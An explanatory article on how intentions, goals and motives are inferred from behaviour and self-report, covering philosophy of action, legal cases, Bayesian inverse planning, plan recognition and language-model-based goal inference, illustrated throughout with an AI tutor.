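# Inferring human intentions and motives from behaviour and self-report in human–AI interaction

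## Actions, goals, intentions, motives and attitudes

Inferring intentions and motives means working out what people are trying to achieve, and why, from what they do and say. People do this all the time, mostly without noticing. AI systems that answer questions, write code or teach now need a version of this skill, because the right help often depends on a purpose the person never mentions.

A student stuck on a proof by induction that is due the next morning asks an AI tutor for the complete solution. The student may intend to study the steps and then do the next problem alone, or just to copy the proof, and the tutor receives the same request in both cases. If the student intends to study, the best reply explains why each step is there and might add a similar problem to try. A student who intends to copy wants the answer without explanation, but a teacher who knew this might well offer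 a hint instead, since copying a proof is poor preparation for an exam.

In everyday speech, "goal", "intention" and "motive" are often interchangeable. Philosophers and lawyers distinguish them, and most of their reasons for doing so also apply to the tutor.

### What makes an action intentional

An action is something a person does, as opposed to something that happens to them. In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. Someone who knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made them jump can give a cause, but not a reason for acting. The question also does not apply if the person replies, "I was not aware I was doing that." It does apply if they reply, "For no particular reason", because a person can doodle intentionally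 without having a reason to. If a student's finger slips and sends half a message, an AI tutor that treats the fragment as a curt demand has mistaken an accident for an intentional action.

Anscombe's best-known example shows why the test needs care. A man is pumping drinking water into the cistern of a house. Someone has put a slow poison in the source and has told him so, and has also told him that the people in the house are party chiefs engaged in mass extermination. As he moves his arm, the man contracts certain muscles, casts a shadow on a rockery, clicks out a rhythm with the pump and poisons the household. These are all true descriptions of one movement. A teaching essay, the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, applies the "Why?" question to several of them. The man can answer that he is poisoning these people because he wants better men in power, but when asked why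 he is tapping out that rhythm, he answers that he had not realised he was. His act is therefore intentional under the first description and unintentional under the second.

The intentional descriptions also fall into an order. The man moves his arm to pump, pumps to replenish the supply, and replenishes the supply to poison the inhabitants. Each description after the first gives his intention in doing what comes before it. Similarly, the student types to ask the tutor, asks the tutor to get the solution, and gets the solution either to learn the method or to finish early. A person or an AI system can observe the first few steps more or less directly but has to infer the last one.

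Philosophers disagree about a variant in which the man knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe held that this is not the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he does poison the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires their harm. His arm moves in the same way whichever account he gives, so the evidence for his indifference is largely his own word. Anscombe went on to ask whether people can settle what their intentions are just by stating them.

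Anscombe also doubted that the real intention is a private inner event, and wanted any enquiry to begin with what a person does. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, points out that one reading of her argument confuses how we find something out with what it is. Physicists learn about electrons from blips on an instrument, but electrons do not consist of blips. This distinction seems right, and anyone building an observer is safer treating behaviour as evidence of an intention, sometimes excellent evidence, than as the intention itself.

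### Goals, intentions and beliefs

A goal is the state of affairs that a person acts to bring about. An intention is a commitment to a course of action for reaching a goal. The student's goal is to have a complete proof, and the intention is to get it by asking the tutor, although a classmate or a textbook might also have provided it.

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued that the long-standing account of an intention as just a desire plus a belief about how to satisfy it leaves out planning. People sometimes choose between conflicting options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive, then organise other things around the choice, though nothing they wanted or believed beforehand favoured it. Intentions are also subject to a stricter standard than desires, because they are parts of a plan that coordinates a person's activities over time, which an impossible plan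 can't do. For example, Bratman could rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he had no time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both.

Bratman's harder example separates aiming at something from intending it. A player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, guiding a missile towards a target in each. Hitting either target earns a reward, but the player knows that the machines will shut down if both targets are about to be hit. Both games are difficult, so trying for both is sensible. If the player hits the first target through skill, the hit was intentional. Yet Bratman argued that the player cannot have intended to hit it. The two attempts are exactly alike, so the player would also have intended to hit the second target, and those intentions cannot both succeed. At most, the player intends to try for each target, and so has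 two goals without being committed to reaching either one in particular.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hugh McCann objected that Bratman's view multiplies intention-like states, and some philosophers still defend reducing intention to desire and belief. On either view, people who have decided what to do tend to stop reconsidering and start looking for means, so an observer can predict their next moves better than from their desires alone. Computer scientists took up this idea early. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, formalised the roles that Bratman assigned to intentions, partly as a specification for artificial agents.

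A belief is a person's view of how things are or will be. It is easy to confuse with an intention because the same sentence can express either. Speaks discusses Anscombe's example "I am going to fail this exam", which is a prediction if the speaker supports it with "I've failed every other one in this class", but expresses an intention if the speaker adds "I really want to annoy my parents". Anscombe made a related point with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list, but if it doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in the shopping.

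Beliefs also matter to the tutor for a more practical reason. A student who wants a hint may ask for a complete solution because they think the tutor can't produce anything else. Correcting that belief changes the request but not what the student wants.

### Motives, preferences and attitudes

A motive is the further want that a goal serves, so it explains why someone has that goal. Bierson and Schwenkler, in *What Is the Bearing of Thinking on Doing?*, imagine seeing someone furtively take the mail from a neighbour's mailbox. The person may be stealing it, or may be collecting it as a favour while the neighbour is on holiday. The furtiveness suggests theft, but it wouldn't itself make the act a theft. Either way, the person's immediate goal is to get the mail out of the box, just as both versions of the student have the goal of getting the proof.

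Other writers define motive differently. Anscombe treated motive as a wider notion than intention, since she also counted revenge, which looks back to an injury, and friendship, which puts an act in a certain light. In *The Unity of Motive*, Guver (2024) defines a motive as a "focal desire", the desire whose satisfaction marks the completion of what the person is doing. Guver also describes an ongoing dispute in legal theory over whether motive is separate from intention or a kind of intention. The narrower sense of motive, a further want behind a goal, is enough for the student.

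Criminal courts distinguish intention from motive. In the 1979 Canadian judgment *Lewis v. The Queen*, quoted by the legal-research company Alexi, Justice Dickson described intent as the free use of particular means to produce a particular result, and motive as "that which precedes and induces the exercise of the will". *Mens rea*, a set of notes for law students from E-Law Resources, explains that someone who kills a dying relative to end their pain may have a good motive and still intend to kill.

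The standard illustration in English law that a person can intend something without wanting it comes from the House of Lords' *R v Moloney* (1985). Lord Bridge said that a man who boards a plane at London airport, knowing it is going to Manchester, intends to travel there, even if it is the last place he wants to be and he boards only to escape pursuit. The example also shows that a choice can reveal little about preference, which is a ranking of one option above another. The man ranks Manchester above capture, but he may not rank it above Paris. Similarly, when a student asks for a full solution at midnight, the request shows what the student prefers at that moment, among the options the student has in mind. It is weak evidence of how the student would like to be taught in a quieter week.

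A court that has established intention can usually decide guilt without considering motive. When a student asks a tutor for a proof, the student's intention to obtain it is clear from the request, but which reply would be helpful depends on the student's motive.

Finally, an attitude is a person's lasting evaluation of something, such as trust in an AI system. It can persist even when motives change with the occasion. The number of requests a student makes can therefore be a misleading measure of their attitude toward the tutor. A student who thinks the tutor is unreliable may still use it the night before a deadline because nobody else is awake to help. Another may think highly of it but never ask for a solution because they want to work alone.

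### Behaviour and self-report

*Moloney* shows what evidence a jury has for judging intention. A 22-year-old soldier, who by all accounts loved his stepfather, shot him dead from about six feet away after a drunken contest over who could load a shotgun faster. The question of intention depended on whether he had realised, as he pulled the trigger, that the gun was pointing at his stepfather. The trial judge told the jurors that they could not look into a man's mind and had to decide "by reference to what he did, what he said and all the circumstances".

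The soldier gave two accounts of the shooting. A constable recalled him saying, soon afterwards, that it was "kill or be killed". In a statement signed later that morning, he described the contest and said that he had not aimed. The police had found the stepfather's gun open and unloaded, which fits only the second account. The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter because the directions on intent had confused the jury. Lord Bridge added that if the soldier had known where the gun was pointing, neither his love for his stepfather nor the lack of any rational motive could have rebutted the inference that he intended to kill. He also held that foreseeing a result is not the same as intending it, though a jury may treat foresight as evidence of intention.

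An AI tutor has the same two sources. Behaviour includes what the student types, how long the solution stays open and whether the student attempts the next problem. Self-report is anything people say about their own reasons, conduct, feelings or attitudes, whether in passing, in answer to a question or in a survey afterwards. A single message can contain both. If the student writes "give me the full proof, I want to see how the induction step works", the request is behaviour and the rest is self-report. The student may be sincere, mistaken about their own reasons, or using the words most likely to get a full answer. Behaviour has a different weakness, which is that the same conduct fits more than one reason, as in the mailbox example.

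### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change an opinion. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, and the likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. For each hypothesis, the prior is multiplied by the likelihood, and the product is divided by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. This gives the posterior, which is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence.

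Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that of every 100 students who ask for a complete solution, 40 want to learn from it and 60 want to be finished sooner. The tutor sends the solution, and some students write back to ask why a particular step works. Say that half of the learners do this, and one in ten of the others. That makes 20 learners and 6 others, 26 students in all, so the probability that a student who asks the follow-up question wants to learn is 20 out of 26, or about 77 percent:

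(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.20 / 0.26 ≈ 0.77

Failing to ask is also evidence. Of the 74 students who do not write back, 20 are learners, so the probability that such a student is a learner drops from 40 percent to about 27 percent.

The probability changes only because the two likelihoods differ. If both groups had been equally likely to ask the follow-up question, it would have stayed at 40 percent. The opening request may be uninformative for this reason, since students with either motive may be equally likely to send it. The same reasoning applies to self-report. "I want to understand this" is evidence of a motive to learn only to the extent that learners write it more often than other students do, and that difference narrows if students discover that the phrase gets them fuller answers.

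The rule can mislead when the true motive is not on the list. A student who has finished the proof and only wants to check it has neither of the two listed motives, but the calculation would still divide all the probability between them. The rule also requires likelihoods as inputs, and the ones used here were made up. Inverse planning derives them from a model of the person, by working out what a roughly rational planner would do to pursue each possible goal.

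## Inferring goals by inverse planning

A planner starts from a goal and works out which actions would reach it most efficiently. Inverse planning works backwards from a person's actions to their likely goals. The observer works out how sensible the actions would be for each possible goal and gives more probability to the goals that make them look sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared this to vision, in which the brain recovers a scene from an image, the reverse of computer graphics. Working backwards is harder in both cases because many causes could have produced the same evidence, so the result depends partly on the prior.

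### From a goal to a probability

The calculation begins with a description of the situation, usually a Markov decision process. This lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and what each action leads to and costs. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, the state consists of the positions of the walls, the marked goals and a moving dot. The dot can step in eight compass directions or stay put. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step about 1.41, in proportion to the distance. Staying put also costs 1, and the costs stop once the dot reaches its goal. The same format fits golf, where the state includes the position of the ball, each stroke costs 1 and a difficult shot has an uncertain result.

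A planner then works out, for each possible goal, the total cost of starting with each available action and continuing by the best route. If people always took the cheapest route, an observer could simply rule out every goal that the route didn't suit. But people make mistakes, and a single wrong turn would then rule out the goal they really had. Most models therefore use a softmax rule, which makes cheaper actions more probable without making them certain. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, write it in terms of costs:

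P(action | goal) = exp(−β × cost of that action) / (sum of exp(−β × cost) over all available actions)

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and each cost is the total cost of reaching that goal. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the modelled person picks the best action. When β is zero, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, so actions carry no information. As β grows, the person almost always takes the cheapest option. Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with the priors:

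P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", since this short form leaves out the division by the sum over all the goals.

Suppose a person reaches a fork, and the observer considers only two goals, A and B. The left path is the easier way to A, and the right path is the easier way to B.

| Goal | Cost by the left path | Cost by the right path | Chance of going left, β = 1 | Chance of going left, β = 0.1 |
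|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

With β = 1, someone heading for A goes left with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. For someone heading for B, the figure is 1 / (1 + exp(3)), or about 0.05. If both goals were equally likely beforehand and the person goes left, the probability of A is:

0.88 / (0.88 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95

With β = 0.1 it is only 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.43), or about 0.56. The person made the same choice in both cases, but the observer is less confident when β is lower because the observer assumes the person chooses less reliably.

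For each goal, only the difference in length between the two paths to it affects the result. Moving B ten units further away would lengthen both paths to it equally and leave the result unchanged. The prior can matter as much as β. If only one person in ten heads for A, a left turn at β = 1 raises the probability of A to 67 percent rather than 95.

An observer who assumes a low β needs more evidence. At β = 0.1, the person would have to make about twelve such choices in a row pointing to A before the observer reached 95 percent. A high β lets the observer reach a conclusion sooner, but a slip is then more misleading. If someone who wants A absent-mindedly turns right, an observer using β = 1 still gives A a probability of 11 percent. An observer using β = 5 gives it about 1 in 22,000 and would need a lot of further evidence to correct the error.

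In a maze, the costs come from distance, but for the AI tutor a designer has to guess them, and Bayes' rule does not correct a bad guess. Suppose the two hypotheses are that the student wants to learn and that the student wants to be finished, with equal priors and β = 1. For a student who wants to be finished, the designer guesses a cost in time and effort of 2 for a full solution and 6 for a hint. For a student who wants to learn, the designer guesses a cost of 4 for a full solution, which leaves more work before the exam, and 3 for a hint. If the student then asks for the full solution, the probability that they want to learn is about 21 percent. If the designer had set the learner's cost for a full solution at 2, because a worked example can be a good way to study, the probability would have been 43 percent.

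### Agreement with human observers

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in roughly this way. In their first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The experimenters described the dots as intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Every animation paused partway, and participants picked the most likely goal and rated the others relative to it. The 99 animations varied the path, the position of goal C, and whether the wall in the middle of the maze was solid or had a gap.

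People's judgements about the dot's goal can depend heavily on routes it didn't take. When the dot went round a solid wall, people gave A and B similar probabilities, because the shortest way to either led round the wall. When the wall had a gap, the same movement made B seem much less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone straight through the gap.

The researchers compared the ratings with the predictions of four models. In the first, the dot had a single fixed goal. In the second, its goal could change along the way. In the third, it could have a subgoal, a place to visit before the final goal. The fourth was a simple heuristic in which the goal was probably whatever the dot had most recently moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average judgments in all three experiments. A correlation of 1 would mean that the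 predictions and judgments rose and fell exactly together.

| Model | Experiment 1: goal at the pause | Experiment 2: goal at an earlier point | Experiment 3: predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

A high correlation, such as the heuristic's 0.96 in the first experiment, is weak evidence for choosing between the models, because all four gave similar answers on most trials. The heuristic failed on a small group of trials in which the wall had a gap and the dot's latest steps fitted A and B equally well. If the dot had gone round the wall, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because the dot had passed up the shortcut to B. The heuristic, which ignores everything before the latest step, rated the two almost equally. When the dot then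 turned clearly towards B on some of these trials, people switched to B at once, but the fixed-goal model continued to favour A because of the earlier steps.

In the second experiment, 16 participants saw a longer stretch of each path and then judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models fell to about 0.57 and 0.58. Both assume one final goal for the whole path, so they gave the same answer for every point along it, while people's answers changed.

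The value of β that best fitted the changing-goals model also fell, from 2 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second task may have been harder, and that their instructions may have contributed, because they had told participants that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go. In these experiments β describes what observers assume about the agent they are watching, and nobody measured it from a real person's behaviour.

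The third experiment supported the subgoal model. Twenty-three participants saw complete paths and predicted how the same alien would travel from a new starting point. If it had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same spot, they expected it to do so again, especially if it had come from different directions. The changing-goals model explained each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more changes of goal in future. The subgoal model risks overfitting, because some sequence of subgoals will fit any path perfectly. Its prior makes extra subgoals less probable, so it infers one only when a detour is too large or too consistent to be random variation.

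No single model matched participants' judgments best in every experiment. The researchers explain this by proposing that people infer what kind of goal an agent has as well as which specific goal it is. In each experiment, the model that best matched participants' judgments also gave the whole set of animations the highest probability, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

All these correlations measure agreement with human observers, not whether the inferred goals were correct. The experimenters designed the paths, so there was no real traveller whose goal could be checked against the participants' answers. A model that reproduced a common human mistake would have scored better than one that avoided it. An AI tutor with a correlation of 0.97 on a similar test would judge students much as other people do, so it could also make their mistakes, such as taking a struggling student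 for a lazy one.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

The dots in these mazes represented agents who knew where everything was, but real people often act on false beliefs. An observer who overlooks this can misjudge what they want. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended inverse planning to infer beliefs and desires together.

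The main example is a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. When the student leaves the office, they can see the Korean truck, but a building hides the other spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, then turns back and eats Korean food. People who watched this judged that the student wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The Mexican truck never appears in the scene, so a rule that picks a goal from the objects in view could not have identified it as the favourite.

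To make this inference, the model uses a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the person sees only part of the world and holds probabilities about the rest. For a single action, the calculation multiplies four terms:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

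The last term is the prior. The others cover what the student could see from a given place, how seeing it would change the student's beliefs, and what a student with those beliefs would do. The softmax rule again gives the probability of the action. The observer considers combinations of beliefs and desires, so evidence about one also changes the estimate of the other.

Across 73 scenarios with 16 participants, the model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the researchers made the model assume that the student already knew where every truck was, the correlation fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. When they made it treat walking as effortless, so that a detour was no longer evidence that the student expected something worth the walk, the correlation fell to 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs.

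A heuristic that used only the direction of movement did almost as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62). Its predictions for beliefs fell mostly into two clusters, with little variation within either. The evidence on desires is weaker than the number of scenarios, 73, suggests, because people's ratings of desires differed mainly between seven broad types of scenario, and within a type the model's predictions had almost no relation to the ratings. The researchers also excluded five scenarios in which the student's behaviour did not fit the assumption of a rational agent. This was reasonable for testing their theory, but an AI tutor would have to interpret such behaviour too.

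In a second experiment, participants could not see the food carts and had to infer their locations from the path of a traveller who could see them. The full model again reached 0.91, against 0.46 to 0.63 for the alternatives. This is a harder test for the heuristic because the question was about the world and did not directly mention anyone's mind. People still seem to have answered it by reasoning about what the traveller saw and wanted.

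Joint inference also helps when a student asks the tutor for a complete solution only because they think it can't give hints. A tutor that assumes students know everything it can do will conclude that this student prefers complete solutions. Allowing for a false belief lets the tutor divide the probability between the two explanations, then shift it sharply toward the false belief if the student later writes something like "oh, can you do hints?"

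Watching for longer usually improves an inference but takes time. Ying and colleagues studied this trade-off with a treasure-hunt game. Players could pay a small cost to watch another player, who knew which of several wizards held an amulet, or a larger cost to explore for themselves. The researchers' model inferred the other player's goal and stopped watching when the expected benefit of further steps no longer covered the cost. How long it watched correlated at 0.83 with how long people watched. On one map, people watched for about 3 steps on average, and for 7 when the researchers added two more wizards who might have had the amulet. People also stopped early if the other player turned out to be after a treasure that didn't require the amulet the watchers needed. A tutor has a similar choice between answering now and waiting for a message that might reveal more, while the student's deadline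 gets closer.

### People who plan only a few steps ahead

The softmax rule treats human error as a mistake in choosing an action. The modelled person knows how good every route is but occasionally takes a worse one. Many real mistakes happen earlier, during planning, when people plan only a few steps ahead, act, and find that the plan doesn't work. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models these planning mistakes.

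One test game for goal inference is a maze with doors, keys and three coloured gems, in which each key opens only one door. A player who wants the blue gem might use a key on the nearest door to get closer, then find too late that the route needs two more keys. Someone who plans only a few moves ahead could easily do this, though nobody with the same goal and perfect foresight would.

The modelled player searches for a plan until a limited budget runs out, carries out the best partial plan it has found, and then plans again. The budget varies at random but is usually medium-sized, since very short plans are little use and very long ones take too much effort. The search is also noisy because it uses a form of the softmax rule to choose which possibility to explore next, so randomness now affects the planning instead of the choice of actions.

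The observer infers the goal by keeping a collection of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. Guesses that fit each new observation gain weight. The observer extends a plan only when the player has gone beyond it, which saves a lot of computing. In the gem game, this method needed about 3 seconds to start. A standard softmax method needed about 55 minutes because it had to solve the maze for every goal in advance, and it still did no better than chance.

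In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge ten paths in the gem game, six of which involved poor or failed plans. The limited-planner model's inferences correlated with their judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a softmax model. On one path, the player turned back for a second key that only the blue gem required. People and the limited-planner model then gave blue a higher probability, but the softmax model continued to give a high probability to another gem, because it treats undoing a step as a fairly ordinary mistake. The gap between the models is large, but the exact figures are uncertain with so few people.

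This study also scored inferences against the true goal, unlike the 2009 and 2017 experiments. With three quarters of a path visible, the model's top choice was correct on 79 percent of human-made paths in the gem game, compared with 33 percent for guessing. In a game of stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words, it was correct on 73 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Five people supplied 30 paths each.

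In the same study, the softmax model matched human judgments poorly but sometimes identified the true goal more accurately than the limited-planner model. With three quarters of each computer-generated path visible, it picked the true goal more often in all four test games, including by 80 percent to 74 in the gem game. However, the researchers had given it access to the paths beforehand, which no live system could have. Early in the gem game's paths, the limited-planner model was well ahead, at 74 percent to 44. Early accuracy matters more for a system meant to help before the person has finished.

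Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude more broadly that a system should not take failure to reach a goal as evidence that the person never wanted it. A student who asks for a full proof at midnight may have meant to work through it all week and planned badly. A system that assumes perfect planning would treat the late start as evidence against a motive to learn, while one that assumes limited planning would give it less weight. How far to trust any such model of human error is a separate problem. This study, too, assumed a fixed list of final goals, which restricts it further.

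### Language models as sources of hypotheses and likelihoods

Someone has to write down the possible goals, the available actions and the costs for all of these models. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Alice and Bob, who share one burrito at a food truck. What an observer can infer from their sharing depends on what else the observer thinks they could have done. Standard tests of inverse planning supply the alternatives, so they leave out the task of thinking of them, which people have to do for themselves. The paper uses one language-model component to propose alternatives and another to evaluate them.

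Ordinary planners are still used where people can list the possible goals in advance. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes a goal recogniser that measures how efficiently the observed actions serve each goal, then converts the result into a likelihood with a Boltzmann distribution (the softmax rule). Related plan-recognition systems compare plan costs directly.

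A language model can also weigh the goals without a planner. In a reasoning excerpt from *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model working on a block-stacking puzzle judged that a single action did not help tell the goals apart and gave them all equal likelihood, which is right if that judgment is correct. In another excerpt, after block A went onto S and C onto A, the model picked the goal that included that stack.

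In other systems, the language model supplies probabilities and Bayes' rule combines them. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose a few values for each unknown, such as a person's goal or belief, and to estimate the probabilities that the calculation needs. The system starts with as few unknowns as possible. It adds others, or looks further back in time, when the gain in certainty justifies the extra computing.

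In one of their examples, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her noticing, and she starts arranging them for a customer's anniversary. The system's first model leaves out the arranging and gives a 50 percent probability that she believes the roses are fresh. The system then adds her action and her goal, which help because she is much more likely to arrange the roses if she thinks they are fresh than if she knows they are ruined.

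AutoToM answered 80.9 percent of questions correctly on average across five benchmarks, while GPT-4o, the language model it used, scored 63.4 percent on its own. The improvement was largest on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people searching for objects in simulated apartments, where accuracy rose from 44 to 75.5 percent. On BigToM, a set of open-ended stories, it rose only from 82.4 to 86.9 percent. Inverse planning seems to help most when the observer has to keep track of many actions.

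The system's rule for adding unknowns favours more certain answers, which can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also report that the language model can misjudge likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar. This would matter for the tutor, because "wants to understand the proof" and "wants to be able to explain the proof if asked" are close in wording but might call for different help.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, use a language model in place of the softmax rule. At each step, the model estimates the probability that a person with a given goal and belief would take the observed action. To compare two goals, the method divides one probability by the other and adds up the logarithms of these ratios over all the steps, along with a term for how well each hypothesis explains the person's latest belief.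 At the fork with β = 1, the left turn would contribute log(0.88 / 0.05), or about 2.9, in favour of A. Many actions that each favour the same goal only weakly can add up to a confident answer.

Large models encode more knowledge of everyday life than small ones, but training them for a particular task is expensive. The researchers trained a small model on simulated household behaviour, measured how the training changed its probabilities, and applied the same change to the probabilities of a larger model, with up to 405 billion parameters, that had not had this training. The combined system scored 81.3 percent on MMToM-QA, 4.6 points above the previous best, while people scored 93 percent.

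Newer language models have overtaken the ones in both of these 2025 studies, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Comparing the same model with and without inverse planning is more useful, though that gap may have changed too. These benchmarks have correct answers, but on MMToM-QA a simulator produces the behaviour. A simulated person who searches efficiently for one assigned object is close to what inverse planning assumes, and a real student's behaviour may fit that assumption much less well.

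*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) combines a vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, with a planner to infer goals from real people's demonstrations. A robot watches a person do a household task by remote control one to three times, then has to do the task with new objects in a new layout. The vision-language model proposes explanations of the person's goal, each written as a short computer program, such as one that puts utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. The planner scores each explanation by how rational the demonstration would have been if that explanation were true, and the vision-language model uses the scores to propose better ones.

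The scoring uses two rationality parameters, one for choosing a strategy and one for carrying it out, since a person can choose a sensible plan and execute it clumsily. It also takes into account strategies the person could have used but did not, because a detour is evidence of a subgoal only if a more direct plan was available. Similarly, the route round the wall was evidence against B only when the wall had a gap.

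Explanations can also differ in how specific they are. Suppose the person puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright all the way. "Put the mug on the coaster" fits what happened, but few efficient ways of doing that would keep the mug upright by chance. The demonstration therefore favours an explanation that includes keeping it upright.

On two-dimensional tasks that involved moving objects to the right places, the full system succeeded in new scenes 30 percent of the time after one demonstration and 59 percent after three. Without the planner's scores, it succeeded 19 and 22 percent of the time, so the extra demonstrations helped little. On tasks that also involved conditions or counting, the success rate after three demonstrations was 24 percent with the scores and 14 percent without them.

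Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on four tidying and sorting tasks with a real robot arm. Human judges compared the inferred program with what the demonstrator had intended and found a match on three of the four tasks, whether the robot had seen one demonstration or three. The resulting plan would achieve the task in 42 percent of new scenes after one demonstration and 57 percent after three. Without the planner's scores, the figure after three demonstrations was 10 percent. Four tasks are too few to show how often the method would recover intentions in an ordinary home, but the study did test whether it recovered the demonstrator's real intention, which is what a helpful system needs to get right.

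The robot then acts on the highest-scoring explanation and discards the probabilities of the others. Zandonati and colleagues propose using the remaining uncertainty to make the teaching interactive, so that a robot could learn from a person while they work together.

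## Recognising intentions from plans, movement and conversation

Intention recognition means identifying which plan or goal a person is pursuing while they are still acting. An assistant has to do this early, because it can no longer help once the person has finished. Inverse planning is one way to do it.

How much people's actions reveal depends partly on what they know about the observer. In keyhole recognition, the person is unaware of the observer and acts as they would alone. In intended recognition, the person wants to be understood and makes their purpose plain, for example by indicating before turning a car. In adversarial recognition, the person wants to mislead the observer.

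One message to an AI tutor can involve all three. A student who asks for a complete proof wants the tutor to understand the request, so they word it clearly. They probably don't think about what the late hour or the curt phrasing might reveal about their motive. If they add "I want to understand this" only to get a fuller answer, they are trying to mislead the tutor.

Most of the methods below treat the person as unaware of the observer. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* instead describes a planner that makes its own goal easy to recognise by choosing the plan that best distinguishes that goal from others an observer might consider. For example, a robot reaching for one of two cups might swing its arm wide at the start so that a person nearby can tell at once which cup it will pick up.

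### Plan libraries

Early systems recognised plans by looking them up in a plan library, where the designer had listed every plan the system should know and the steps in each. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) sets out a logic for doing this, following Kautz's earlier work with James Allen. Its small example has four plans: hunting (get a gun and go to the woods), robbing a bank (get a gun and go to the bank), hiking (go to the woods) and cashing a cheque (go to the bank).

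If the observer sees someone get a gun, the library alone supports no conclusion. It includes the fact that hunters get guns, but it doesn't follow that anyone who gets a gun is a hunter. Kautz therefore assumed that the library is complete, meaning every step belongs to some plan in it, so the person must be either hunting or robbing a bank. If the person then goes to the bank, they could be a robber, or a hunter stopping to cash a cheque. Kautz also assumed that people are carrying out as few plans as possible, which leaves only the robbery.

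The simplest explanation is not always the most probable, though. Suppose on a given day one person in 10,000 gets a gun for a hunting trip and cashes a cheque, while one in a million robs a bank. The innocent explanation is then a hundred times more likely. Kautz acknowledged that a probabilistic approach, unlike this logic, could allow for some plans being more common than others.

Kautz also restricted the method to "stereotypical behavior", where a designer can list in advance every way of reaching a goal. Letting the system build new plans from individual actions would have made it more flexible, but given it an infinite number of explanations to search.

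### Planners in place of libraries

A planner can construct plans from a description of the available actions, so nobody has to list them. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, used ordinary planning software to find two costs for each possible goal. One is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in the right order, and the other is the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. Subtracting the cost without the observed actions from the cost with them gives a difference, Δ, and the likelihood is:

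P(observed actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

Suppose someone takes a saucepan out of a cupboard, and the observer thinks they want either tea or soup. Tea costs 7 units of effort with the saucepan and 5 with the kettle, so Δ is 2. Soup costs 6 with the saucepan and 9 without it, so Δ is −3. With β = 1, the likelihoods are:

Tea: 1 / (1 + exp(2)) ≈ 0.12

Soup: 1 / (1 + exp(−3)) ≈ 0.95

If tea and soup were equally likely beforehand, the probability of soup is now 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or about 89 percent.

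For a single choice between two paths, this formula gives the same answer as the softmax rule. Its advantage is that it treats a whole series of observed actions as one choice, to include them or not, so the observer can miss some of the actions in between. To find the two costs, the researchers attached a marker to each observed action that switches on only if the previous observed action's marker is already on. The planner then searches for the lowest-cost way to reach the goal, once with the last marker on and once with it off.

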